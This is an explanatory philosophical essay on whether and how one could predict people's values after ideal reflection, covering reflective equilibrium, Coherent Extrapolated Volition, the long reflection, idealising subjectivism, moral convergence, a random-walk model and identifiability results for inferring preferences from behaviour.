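# Predicting what people would value after ideal reflection from how they reason now

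## What is being predicted, and from what

Several theories of value, and some plans for humanity's long-term future, depend on what people would conclude if they reflected with full information, plenty of time and no pressure from rivals. Nobody has ever reflected under these conditions, so any claim about what people would conclude is a prediction. The evidence for it comes from people who reasoned in a hurry, with partial information, and often with something to gain or lose from the answer.

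Suppose a town councillor defends a limit on new building near the centre. She partly believes in it, because she has read the traffic reports and thinks the old streets are worth keeping. But she also owes her allies on the council, who back the limit, and the voters in her ward like it, so she would probably lose her seat if she changed her mind. She may not know what she would think of the limit if her allies and her seat no longer mattered. All three motives have favoured the limit for years, and her speeches and votes might have been much the same if any one of them had been missing.

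Deliberation is thinking and talking, alone or together, about what to want, believe and do. Reflection is the part of deliberation in which people examine and revise their own values. The councillor is deliberating when she reads a traffic forecast, and her deliberation becomes reflection when she asks whether she really cares more about old streets than about cheap housing. Competition is the contest for status, allies, mates, power and material resources. The social payoff of a view is what a person gains or loses in status, allies or resources by holding or voicing it. Idealised conditions are circumstances better for thinking than real ones, such as full information, ample time, safety and no pressure from rivals. Extrapolation means using what happened under observed conditions to infer what would happen under conditions not yet observed.

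Deliberation and competition are easier to separate by definition than in practice. A council debate is both, and a colleague who gives the councillor a good argument may be informing her, recruiting her, or both. She can't always tell. The social payoff can also affect what she believes, not just what she is willing to say in public. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the research organisation Forethought on whether future people will come to agree about what is good, points out that outward conformity often turns into real belief eventually. One of its examples is the Mormon church, which endorsed polygamy until the US federal government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. So asking the councillor for her honest opinion wouldn't be enough, because the payoff may already have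 shaped it.

Loyalty is also difficult because the councillor, even when thinking at her best, may believe that standing by one's friends is worth something in itself. Better conditions for thinking could include removing the penalties for disloyalty, which are part of her circumstances, but they don't require making her stop caring about her friends, which would change her.

### Will, would and ought

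People easily confuse what the councillor will conclude, what she would conclude in idealised conditions, and what she ought to conclude. Predicting what she will conclude is ordinary political forecasting. It depends on the next election and on who happens to argue with her, and the most likely outcome may be that she holds the seat for twenty years and never reconsiders. We could get that forecast right and still learn almost nothing from it about what she would think without the pressure.

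What a person would think in idealised conditions may also differ from what she ought to think. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, she could miss them however long she reflected, and her verdict would at most be evidence about them. Idealising subjectivists deny this gap. They hold that the attitudes a person would have after idealisation determine what is valuable for her, so successfully predicting her reflective verdict would also reveal what is valuable for her.

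Forethought asks separately whether most people with power would reach the same correct view of what a good future consists in under "reasonably good conditions", whether they would then care enough to pursue it, and how likely those conditions are to arise. On this division, people could all agree but be wrong, or recognise the correct view but care little about pursuing it. Forethought also distinguishes a person who simply wants to help the poor from a person who wants to do whatever is best and currently believes that this means helping the poor. Only the second person would change course on learning that something else was better. So even a perfect forecast of people's beliefs after reflection would not settle how they would act on them.

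### Three proposals that depend on the answer

The political philosopher John Rawls proposed reflective equilibrium in 1971 as a way of justifying moral principles. It starts from considered judgements, which Carl Knight's *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes as judgements made under idealised circumstances and without errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls required that the person be able to judge well (reasonably well informed, for example), be in a position to do so (not scared or upset), and want the right answer, which is doubtful if she stands to gain or lose by the result. The councillor does not meet the last condition, so her verdict on the building limit would not qualify as a starting point. The person then looks for general principles that fit the judgements that do qualify, and revises principles and judgements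 against each other until they agree. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, she considers every principle she might plausibly accept and all the relevant arguments, though he doubted that anyone could ever finish doing this.

Rawls would also discard judgements made with hesitation. The encyclopedia describes an objection to this, using the example of someone with far-right commitments who is somewhat drawn to equality and liberty but not very confident about either. Those weak judgements might have turned out to have principled support if they had been included. A forecaster who counts only the councillor's firm convictions could make the same mistake by ignoring a faint doubt about rents that would have led, on reflection, to a change of mind.

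The idea originally concerned one person's own reflection. Rawls later looked for principles that everyone would affirm in their considered judgements, but he allowed that even a single person might have no unique equilibrium, because where she ends up may depend on both the judgements she starts with and the course her reflection takes.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should be built to do, works on a very different scale. The AI would work out what humankind as a whole would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had also grown up further together. Its programmers would not write their own values into it. In Yudkowsky's simplest illustration, Fred asks for box A because he wants the diamond and believes it is in there, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A,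 but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B.

A harder case is closer to the councillor's. Fred decides to kill Steve, and explains that Steve hurts other people and has to be stopped. Yudkowsky supposes that we can look inside Fred's mind, and that we find he hates Steve and the rest is rationalisation. We also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow his hatred. With the hatred reduced, the extrapolated Fred is horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This works because the extrapolator can read Fred's motives and Fred wants to be rid of the one that drives him. Nobody can read the councillor's motives in this way, and she may not want to be less loyal.

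Yudkowsky names three problems with extrapolating a person's wishes: spread, muddle and distance. Spread is unpredictability in the extrapolated wish. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now: at short distance he would readily agree, at medium distance he would first need long education and argument, and at long distance he would find it incomprehensible. When wishes are combined across humankind, Yudkowsky counts how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a firm preference of 10% might offset a weak and muddled one of 60%. In his proposal, the AI should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. If people's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, it should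 leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes the aim in terms close to Rawls's: to "superpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species". He meant the 2004 procedure only as a starting point that humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace, and he called parts of the 2004 essay obsolete in the essay itself. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a more recent forum post, criticizes the extrapolation as loosely defined and says nobody can yet tell whether it converges, or whether it converges on one thing. The post adds that no replacement is widely accepted.

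The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord would have people do the reflecting themselves. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the early statements of this idea. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, defined the long reflection as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value before it takes an irreversible step such as spreading to the stars. MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, with the risk of extinction already close to zero. He would also like them to have higher intelligence, more empirical knowledge, more empathy and better cooperation, because these look good whichever moral view is right. AI systems could supply arguments, but he would leave the judgements to people, at least at first. He favours this long reflection partly because Aristotle,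 who was brilliant and morally serious, still defended slavery, and he thinks we are probably making equally serious errors now.

Ord makes a similar argument in the Future of Life Institute's interview on *The Precipice*, his 2020 book about threats to humanity's future. He says people should first make that future secure and can leave the fundamental nature of goodness for later. But people have to settle some philosophical questions before good conditions for reflection arrive, including how to estimate unprecedented risks. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the book observes that someone more sceptical about such estimates might put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next century at one in 1,000, while Ord puts it at one in six.

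The proposals rely on prediction to different degrees. Yudkowsky's machine would have to compute the answer before anyone had reached it. Under the long reflection, people would reach the conclusion themselves, so nobody needs to forecast it. But somebody still has to decide whether such a long wait is worth arranging, and that depends on expecting the process to lead to a good result. A philosopher can attempt a modest reflective equilibrium on her own, and she starts predicting only when she claims that other people would agree with her on reflection.

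### What an extrapolation needs

First, the prediction needs a determinate target. "What the councillor would think with full information" leaves several conditions unspecified. The information could cover only traffic and rents, or also a vivid sense of what it is like to move away because the rent went up. She could think for a week or for eighty years, and with different people. If equally reasonable ways of filling in these conditions give opposite verdicts, there is no single verdict to predict. Philosophers have raised objections of this kind against idealisation in general. However, a determinate target can also be a probability or a range. Yudkowsky allows that a person may predictably have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and "she would end up somewhere in this range" could be a good forecast about the councillor.

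The forecaster also has to know the process that leads from what a person starts with to what she concludes, well enough to work out what she would conclude from a different start. The forecaster can't learn it from the councillor's voting record, because conviction, loyalty and ambition would each explain the record equally well. Small errors about the process can also grow as reflection continues. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking: two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres must still be near each other, but that is little reason to expect them to be close after a hundred miles. On this view, people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their agreement today is weak evidence about where much longer reflection would take them.

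Even if someone knew the process, a prediction would still depend on invariance, the assumption that the process keeps working the same way when conditions change. Ord gives an example from another subject. Humanity has survived natural hazards for some 2,000 centuries, which suggests that the risk per century is low, but only if the risk has been constant or there is no reason to expect it to have risen. The inference is weaker for pandemics, because aeroplanes now carry diseases between continents far faster than anything did for most of that time.

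Moral trends raise the same problem. Forethought offers several explanations for the apparent spread of liberal values: it was a wave that could have gone another way, these values bring economic advantages in a post-industrial society, or global trade rewards conformity. If any of these is right, the trend need not continue once the conditions behind it are gone. Idealised conditions would remove much more, including the competition under which nearly all recorded argument took place. For this reason, the writer Wei Dai doubts that past deliberation is much of a guide to ideal deliberation.

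Finally, we need some way to check the result. If the extrapolated view is close to what the person thinks now, we can explain it to her and see whether she agrees. She can't follow the explanation when the view is far from her current one, so her rejecting it wouldn't show that the result is wrong. MacAskill suggests looking for convergence. He would hope that very well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct moral view if there is one, and he would doubt that there is one if they didn't. But they could also converge because they share a mistake, and nobody can observe the convergence in advance.

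Only partial checks remain. For instance, the councillor might retire, and someone could compare her opinion a year later with a forecast made while she held office. Her career would no longer depend on the limit, but her friends and her twenty years of speeches in its favour could still influence her. A correct forecast would therefore justify trusting such forecasts only slightly beyond ordinary conditions.

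Philosophical argument mainly addresses whether there is a definite answer to what people would value after ideal reflection. Formal models and theories of why people argue help describe the process of reflection. Experiments, observed deliberation, history and surveys provide evidence on whether that process still holds when conditions change. Computer models that predict people from their past answers help show what anyone could check.

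## Philosophical arguments: is there one answer that ideal reflection would reach?

If ideal reflection could end in several different places, nobody can predict a single endpoint, however much they know about how people reason. This matters most to idealising subjectivists, who hold that something is intrinsically valuable for a person if, only if, and because she would have certain favourable attitudes to it after going through a certain idealising procedure. The attitudes could be desires, judgements, commitments or plans. The procedure could, for example, give her more information or make her more consistent. "Valuable for a person" here means that the thing gives her a reason to act, whether or not it gives anyone else one.

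Moral realists think that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitudes to them. They could still agree with subjectivists that a fully informed person would want exactly the valuable things, but the two sides would explain this differently. The realist would say that the information had let her see the things' value, while the subjectivist says that they are valuable because she would want them. A realist can therefore ask whether a way of reflecting leads reliably to the truth, but a subjectivist has no separate truth to compare the result with.

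### From an ideal observer to a better-informed self

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed, roughly, that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. His observer knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise normal. The observer isn't anyone in particular, so what is right doesn't vary from person to person.

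In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asked which of a particular person's desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning bringing the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly. He counted the desires that survive as rational. Two people could go through the same treatment and end up wanting different things.

Peter Railton changed the question again in 1986, asking what a fully informed version of you would want you to want, given your actual situation. He asked this because what that version wants for itself might be no use to you, such as an afternoon with a difficult problem in mathematics. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this better-informed self an Ideal Advisor.

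These theories appeal to people because we can be wrong about what to want. Loeb (1995) gives the example of wanting to see a man hanged, then learning that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives more examples in a 2021 essay. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. Betty feels passionately about a cause, but would reject those feelings if she knew they came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. He also thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. If he had to drop one of these three opinions, he would drop the last.

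Alfred wants a conscious animal to be happy but has the facts wrong, so telling him the facts corrects his mistake without changing what he ultimately wants. Betty's and Giovanni's cases are harder. Betty has to treat where a feeling came from as a reason to reject it, while the councillor, who values loyalty, might learn the same thing about herself and still support the building limit. (Whether an idealised Betty would still want to impress people is a separate question.) Giovanni has three opinions that don't fit together, and learning more about suits and children wouldn't show him which to give up. Carlsmith suspects that people accept idealising subjectivism partly because they confuse it with correcting mistakes like Alfred's.

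### Who chooses the procedure?

Some procedures plainly change people in the wrong way. Enough brainwashing or rewiring could make you want to eat bricks above all else. A subjectivist has to exclude such procedures, but can't do so by saying that they lead you away from your true values, because on this view you have no true values until the right procedure produces them.

Carlsmith compares people with an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" into a slot. We could make the robot cleverer and better informed, then look in the slot to check that it still had the same goal. Humans have no such slot. Their desires, habits and principles conflict, and the point of idealising them is to get something coherent. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the idealisation procedure: without reference to the person's attitudes, by her actual attitudes, or by her idealised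 attitudes. He finds problems with all three.

Full information is Carlsmith's best candidate for a procedure that would be right whatever the person's attitudes. Someone who knew everything would have no reason to put off a decision in case she learned something new. But nobody could know everything with a human brain, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world, in which light bounces between tiny mirror-like machines in enormously complex patterns. The machines are computing something that ordinary Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it's a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and thinks it probably isn't conscious. Ordinary Joe could create either this world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

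By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe, his idealized self, if he went through the same procedure. But he still can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has just become alien. We wouldn't decide what an ant really values by asking what it would want if it knew everything, and Carlsmith isn't sure why humans should be different.

The same doubt comes up with ordinary brains. Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists. You consider yourself an altruist, but you learn that it would convert you too. If your idealised self has read everything, she has read this novel. After reading it, you would say it had helped you see the truth, although now you would probably call it brainwashing. One test is to distrust any influence that could have convinced you of anything. But people grow attached to whichever town they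 grew up in, and few think they should give up that attachment. The test also doesn't rule out the novel, because the novel's power to convert people depends on its content.

What you would value after ideal reflection may also depend on the order of your experiences. Suppose two idealised versions of you eventually read all the same books and have all the same experiences. One starts with a novel that makes them an egoist, and interprets everything afterwards that way. The other first spends years looking after a sick friend, and then finds the novel silly. Both end up fully informed, so we can't use full information to decide which of them to listen to. Ordinary lives show the same path dependence. In Carlsmith's example, you follow a new partner to Delaware for her medical training, take up the Stoics because she loves them, and make libertarian friends.

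Information also can't settle how someone should weigh two things she wants for their own sake. The councillor could know every effect of the building limit on every resident and still have to decide how much old streets matter compared with low rents. Similarly, someone using reflective equilibrium has to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. Philosophers have begun to simulate the method on computers to see how much such choices matter. Borrowing standards from science, where we can check the answers, may not help a subjectivist make these choices. If scientists are right to prefer simple theories, that's presumably because the truth is often simple, and subjectivists don't think there is an independent truth about value. Requiring empathy or a calm mood doesn't help either, because someone has to value empathy and calm in the first place.

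So perhaps the person's present attitudes should determine the procedure. Yudkowsky does this in part when he appeals to the people we wish we were. However, a person may have no settled opinion about how to reflect. If you asked Bob to set up a panel to work out his values, his choice of panel might depend on the weather, his breakfast or the books he had read lately. If you then asked him which choice represents him best, his answer might depend on the same things.

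It's also unclear why a desire about one's own desires should have priority. In another of Carlsmith's cases, Harriet has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't have it. Most people would side with the second desire. But both desires are hers, and a subjectivist has to explain why the second should have priority without relying on the idea that cruelty is bad whatever anyone wants.

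People's present attitudes can also lead them to choose a bad way of reflecting. Some people would fix certain beliefs at the start and never listen to evidence against them. The councillor might sincerely prefer to reflect only with her allies. If her preference settles what counts as ideal reflection, that preference can't be mistaken.

The natural reply is that she wouldn't prefer this if she were thinking better. But that reply uses her idealised attitudes to choose the idealisation procedure, so we need to know which procedure produced those attitudes. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would elect. Accepting any procedure that a person would endorse after going through it is far too permissive, because someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips would endorse the brainwashing for leading to more paperclips. Escaping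 the circle by stipulating one procedure looks arbitrary. If we say that your values are whatever ten copies of you would conclude after a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step, it is unclear why we shouldn't choose a hundred copies or a billion years instead.

These difficulties affect a prediction's authority more than whether one can be made. A forecaster could stipulate ten copies of a person and a thousand years of reflection, and try to work out what the copies would say. Her question would be definite, though perhaps hopeless. But if Carlsmith is right, she couldn't say that the answer reveals what the person really values, because an equally reasonable stipulation might give a different answer. Carlsmith concludes that our idealised selves are possible advisers, and that we have to choose how far to listen to them. When a friend worried that his idealised self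 might turn out like Voldemort, Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject that self.

### Could anyone be fully informed?

Carlsmith's galaxy Joe is strange but seems possible. David Sobel doubted that such an adviser could exist, and in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) he called the whole approach "unworkable". To rank the lives open to a person, her adviser has to know what each would be like from the inside, and some experiences get in the way of others. For example, an adviser who has gone through many possible first kisses can't experience the next one as someone who has never kissed anybody. We could imagine wiping her memory after each one, but to compare them she would eventually have to remember them all, and she would do so as someone who has had hundreds of first kisses.

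Sobel also argued (quoted in Murphy 1999) that the limitations full information removes do much to shape our capacity to value things as we do. For example, a career or a marriage may matter to someone partly because she can't try all the others.

Rosati objects first that the adviser's wishes may not matter to the person who gets the advice. Norlin (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, a review of her paper, gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to feel the friends' discomfort to understand it fully, so the adviser needs empathy. If the person has none, she may be as unmoved by the adviser's wishes as a chocolate-hater would be by the wishes of an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate.

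Rosati also thinks the adviser may be impossible. When you choose between a life of sympathy and a life of resolutely ignoring other people's feelings, you also choose which sensibilities to develop, whereas choosing liquorice ice cream over peach leaves your tastes unchanged. Normally only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

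Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that the adviser is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person herself is capable of knowing. He thinks Rosati might accept this weaker standard, since she writes about ordinary conditions in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. It would also help a forecaster, who could observe people when they come close to these conditions, as they sometimes do. But the forecast would then be about a well-rested, well-informed person, and the long reflection that MacAskill and Ord have in mind goes far beyond that.

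Norlin treats it as an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisers wanted. Forethought is pessimistic, suspecting that most people today would reject the idea of reflecting on the good as confused, expect reflection not to change their minds, or find their reflective selves undesirably alien. An adviser with time could explain the reasoning, but a person may not be convinced in an afternoon by an argument that would convince her after a million years of thought. Forethought compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

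### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) asks why a subjectivist should prefer idealised attitudes to actual ones. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) sets out Enoch's argument before replying to it. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to put a fresh battery in your watch, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and a new battery couldn't improve it. Similarly, Enoch argues, it makes sense to base someone's desires on better information if they are a guide to something independent of them. A subjectivist thinks that her desires create value, so she has no obvious reason to improve them first.

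A subjectivist could point out that idealised desires give more plausible results. Enoch replies that this is ad hoc, because a theory needs some reason in its favour besides giving the right answers. The subjectivist could also point out that people ordinarily try to imagine their options fully before deciding. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that they are finding out about values that already exist. He leaves the subjectivist one defence, which is to admit to revising the ordinary idea of value.

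Sobel answers that the idealised person does have facts to get right, namely what her options are like. To find out which ice cream you like best, you might clean your palate between flavours, make sure you're about equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that leftover toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same one. These precautions are sensible even though there's no correct favourite that your liking has to match, and the person who designs the test doesn't need to have an answer in mind. Sobel thinks that a desire formed in ignorance is for the option as you falsely imagine it, and so isn't quite a desire for that option. Enoch replies in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

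The ice-cream test seems a good but limited reply. It gives a subjectivist a reason to provide an accurate picture of each option, but no reason to make anyone more consistent, calmer or kinder, so Carlsmith's questions about those parts of the procedure remain. It also works only if an accurate picture is possible, which Sobel's own argument about first kisses puts in doubt. He accepts that an idealisation that can't supply one loses this justification. Sobel also argues, against Enoch, that nobody would choose full information to get the answers they already wanted, because it's so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. If he is right, forecasters face the same difficulty.

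### Small steps and vague answers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that people could improve their conditions for reflection step by step, without designing the whole procedure in advance. They would first deal with whatever is most obviously bad for their thinking, such as the risk of extinction or destructive conflict. Once they were in a slightly better situation, they would choose the next improvement. They wouldn't have to trust a vastly enhanced mind. The councillor, for example, could probably agree today that she would think better about the building limit with a secure income and a few months off.

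Christiano doesn't claim that this solves the problem. After the obvious improvements, people still have to decide which further changes are improvements. He thinks even the early steps involve value judgements, because a person's desires conflict and a seemingly harmless change may favour some over others. A long chain of steps could also end up far from its start, even if everyone along the way was happy with the next step.

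Another reply is that some vagueness does no harm. Some people are bald, although nobody can say exactly how few hairs that takes. Carlsmith's possible idealised selves may disagree about a lot, but he doubts that many of them want to eat as many bricks as possible or torture cats. If none of the plausible ones do, it would be a mistake for him to spend his life on either. A forecaster can therefore be more confident about what people would reject than about what they would choose. This fits Yudkowsky's rule that preventing something should need less agreement than bringing about something specific.

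Some people go further and treat convergence as a safe bet, but it is safe only for someone who has no firm convictions yet. They argue that if different ways of reflecting lead to the same values, you miss out by sticking to your current ones, and if they don't, all the results are equally good and you lose nothing by following one. But a father who is sure that his children matter more to him than strangers do could lose that conviction by following a partly arbitrary procedure, and by his current values this would be a real loss.

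### Would clear thinkers agree?

Derek Parfit's claim in *On What Matters* (2011) is bolder than the claim that one person's reflection has one end point, because it is about everyone. He thought that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He also argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories come to the same principles, and compared their defenders to people climbing one mountain from different sides. Parfit was a realist, and he accepted that if people would still disagree deeply in such conditions, it would be harder to believe that we can recognise moral truths.

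John Doris and Alexandra Plakias, in "How to Argue about Disagreement" (2008), doubt that the disagreement would go away. Realists can try to attribute each actual disagreement to ignorance of the facts, faulty reasoning or self-interest, so Doris and Plakias look for cases that these explanations don't fit. One comes from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who sent American employers letters from a fictional job applicant with a criminal record. In some letters, he had killed a man who had slept with his fiancée and taunted him about it in a bar. Employers in the South and West answered these letters more sympathetically than employers in the North did, but there was no such difference when the crime was car theft.

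Brandt had found a similar case decades earlier, while studying the ethics of the Hopi in Arizona. Adults didn't object when children played roughly with captured birds, and the birds often died. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, for instance that birds don't feel pain, but couldn't find one.

These cases suggest that some moral disagreement doesn't come from different factual beliefs. But neither the employers nor the Hopi were in ideal conditions, so the cases don't show that the disagreement would survive them. Nisbett and Cohen trace the Southern attitude to herding societies with weak law enforcement, where a man who didn't answer insults with violence could expect to lose his animals. If they are right, competition produced the disagreement, and the disagreement might fade with enough time and safety. Or people might keep the attitude long after the reason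 for it had gone, as the Southern employers seem to have done.

Parfit's claim depends on what counts as a "distorting influence". If we call an influence distorting only when it leads people away from the consensus, nobody can show that the claim is false. To make it testable, we would need to list the distorting influences before looking at who disagrees.

Forethought argues that we shouldn't expect much agreement, whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, the correct view will probably strike most people as very strange. They might believe it and not care, or avoid learning about it because they would then have to act against their interests. If realism is false, ethics has too many open questions for everyone to settle them all the same way. Even two people who only want to maximise happiness may disagree about which experiences are best, including kinds nobody has had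 yet.

How serious this is depends on how much agreement we need. Forethought asks whether people would agree closely enough to bring about a future that is nearly as good as possible, and it assumes that only a narrow range of futures qualify. Someone who only wants to know whether reflective people would still oppose torture can accept many differences of detail.

Forethought does not find present agreement reassuring, because people mostly agree about things that are useful for many different ends. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure diseases. They could work together for a long time on this and other shared goals, such as ending extreme poverty. But as they get better at producing exactly what they want, the first may aim for an unchanging state of bliss with hardly any preferences in it, which the second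 would see as a waste. Forethought admits that some present disagreement is also shallow. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better information could lead them to agree.

### Two people walking from the same spot

Forethought also thinks that people agree today because they haven't reflected for long, and illustrates this by comparing a walk of ten metres with one of a hundred miles. If two people walk in straight lines whose directions differ by one degree, they are about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and 2.8 kilometres apart after a hundred miles. But Forethought describes moral reflection as at least partly a random walk, in which each step goes in a new random direction. Some steps then cancel out, so the walkers separate more slowly.

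Suppose every step has length one. The gap between the walkers is the sum of one walker's steps minus the sum of the other's. If we square this gap and average it over many pairs of walkers, the products of different steps average to zero, because independent steps are as likely to point in opposite directions as in the same direction. Only the squared length of each step is left, so after n steps each, the average squared gap is 2n and a typical gap is √(2n). This is about 4.5 after 10 steps and about 141 after 10,000, so walkers who reflect a thousand times as much end up about 32 times as far apart.

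Nobody has a good way to measure the distance between two moral views or to count the steps people have taken. The numbers are still useful for seeing which assumptions matter. The table gives the typical gap for several kinds of walk, calculated in a similar way.

| How the two walkers move | Gap after 10 steps | Gap after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps of length one | 4.5 | 141 |
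| The same, plus an identical drift in every step | 4.5 | 141 |
| The same step as each other nine times in ten, otherwise independent | 1.4 | 45 |
| Independent steps, but each first goes 1% of the way back to a shared landmark | 4.3 | 10 |
| Independent steps that shrink: 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on | 1.8 | 1.8 |

People's values can change in the same direction without converging. If everyone becomes more concerned about animals at the same rate, their other differences keep growing as before. Hearing mostly the same arguments slows this divergence but doesn't stop it. A pull towards a shared set of values does stop it, even at a strength of 1%, because the pull gets stronger the further someone's values move from that set. The set has to be the same for everyone, and the pull has to last throughout reflection. If each person's temperament pulled her towards a different set of values, people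 would end up with different values.

People who start with similar values could also stay close, even if nothing drew them toward the same answer, if each round of reflection changed their minds less than the one before. People might expect this pattern when they are approaching a reflective equilibrium. But they would agree only because they started close together, so their agreement would not be evidence of whether they had found the truth. People who started far apart would mostly stay far apart.

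After ten steps, the gap is 4.5 without the pull and 4.3 with it. So if people today are near the beginning of the walk, we can't tell from how much they agree whether anything is pulling them together. Forethought's argument is therefore a good reason not to treat present agreement as a sign of future agreement, but it doesn't show that people will drift apart.

Forethought describes two forms a sufficient pull might take. The arguments for the correct moral view could be so much stronger than those for its rivals that people who went wrong would keep encountering them. Or the value of good experiences could be part of how they feel, so that anyone who had one would tend to believe it was good. Both would affect people from very different starting points. Shared human psychology might provide a weaker pull. Nearly everyone dislikes pain, which could keep people's views roughly similar for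 a long time without making them agree on which future is best.

Apparent moral progress in the past might also have happened because people were drawn towards the truth. But wanting to fit in makes people's opinions converge too, so even if we found that their values were converging, we would have to find out how much of this came from good arguments.

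## Formal models: what choices reveal about the values behind them

To find out how much of people's agreement comes from good arguments, we have to separate what they believe from what they gain by saying it. Their behaviour may not be enough for this. Suppose Ruth and Martin sit on the same town council, and each votes for 73% of the building limits proposed over the years. Ruth thinks the limits are good for the town, but several of her friends are builders, and she loses some goodwill whenever she votes for a limit. Martin mildly dislikes the limits, but his voters want them.

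A common formula for choices between two options gives the chance of backing a limit as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v + s)))

where v is conviction and s is social payoff. Positive numbers favour backing the limit, negative numbers count against it, and a total of 0 means a 50% chance. Ruth has v = 2 and s = −1, while Martin has v = −1 and s = 2. Both totals are 1, which gives 73%.

Only the total affects the votes, so no amount of watching Ruth and Martin vote under the same conditions would show which of them believes in the limits. This is a problem of identifiability, which means whether the available data could single out one explanation among those that fit. It matters once conditions change, because the explanations may then predict different votes.

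| | Payoff as now | Payoff halved | No payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (v = 2, s = −1) | 73% | 82% | 88% |
| Martin (v = −1, s = 2) | 73% | 50% | 27% |

The middle column suggests a way to work out v even though we can't remove the payoff entirely. If we could halve the payoff, Ruth would back more limits and Martin fewer. Taking ln(P/(1 − P)) turns each percentage back into a total. Ruth's total is 1 with the full payoff and 1.5 with half of it, so half her payoff is −0.5, the full payoff is −1, and v is 2. Psychologists use the same idea when they run experiments that vary the social payoff.

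The method needs a lot of data because it extrapolates from a small change to a payoff level no one has observed. Even with a hundred votes at each level of payoff, the 95% range for Ruth's chance of backing a limit if there were no payoff would run from about 71% to 96%. We also have to know how far the payoff fell. If we thought it had halved but it had actually fallen by only a quarter, the same votes would mean that v is 3 and the right forecast is 95%.

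### Values and mistakes

The calculation also relied on the formula, which assumes that Ruth usually votes the way her conviction and her payoff together recommend, with some random slips. If we don't know how a person's values lead to her behaviour, we have to infer both her values and how she acts on them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone can't determine both, even if we know exactly what she would do in every situation.

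A person's policy is what she does in every situation. In this model, her policy comes from a reward function, which gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including her biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce her policy.

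For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner produces the policy whatever the reward function is. Ruth's behavior is therefore consistent with her wanting anything, as long as we suppose that she pursues it in a strange enough way. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that someone who wanted to act on her behalf couldn't rule out a loss at least half as bad as the worst possible one, whatever they did.

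Scientists are used to absurd explanations that fit all the data, and they normally deal with them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that this doesn't help. They measure how complex an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and they describe three absurd ones. Applied to Ruth, these are:

- She values nothing, and votes as she does out of pure habit.
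- In each situation she values doing exactly what she does, and she always picks the action she values most at that moment.
- She hates whatever she does, and always picks the action she values least.

We could write any of these absurd explanations by adding a few lines to the shortest program for Ruth's policy. No explanation that fits can be much shorter than that program, because running the explanation's planner on its reward function produces her policy. The absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation of Ruth can be.

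We can also take a sensible explanation of Ruth's choices, reverse all her values, and have the planner reverse them again before she acts. This adds almost nothing to the program's length. So we can't use simplicity to decide whether Ruth wants a pleasant town or wants an ugly one and systematically fails to bring it about.

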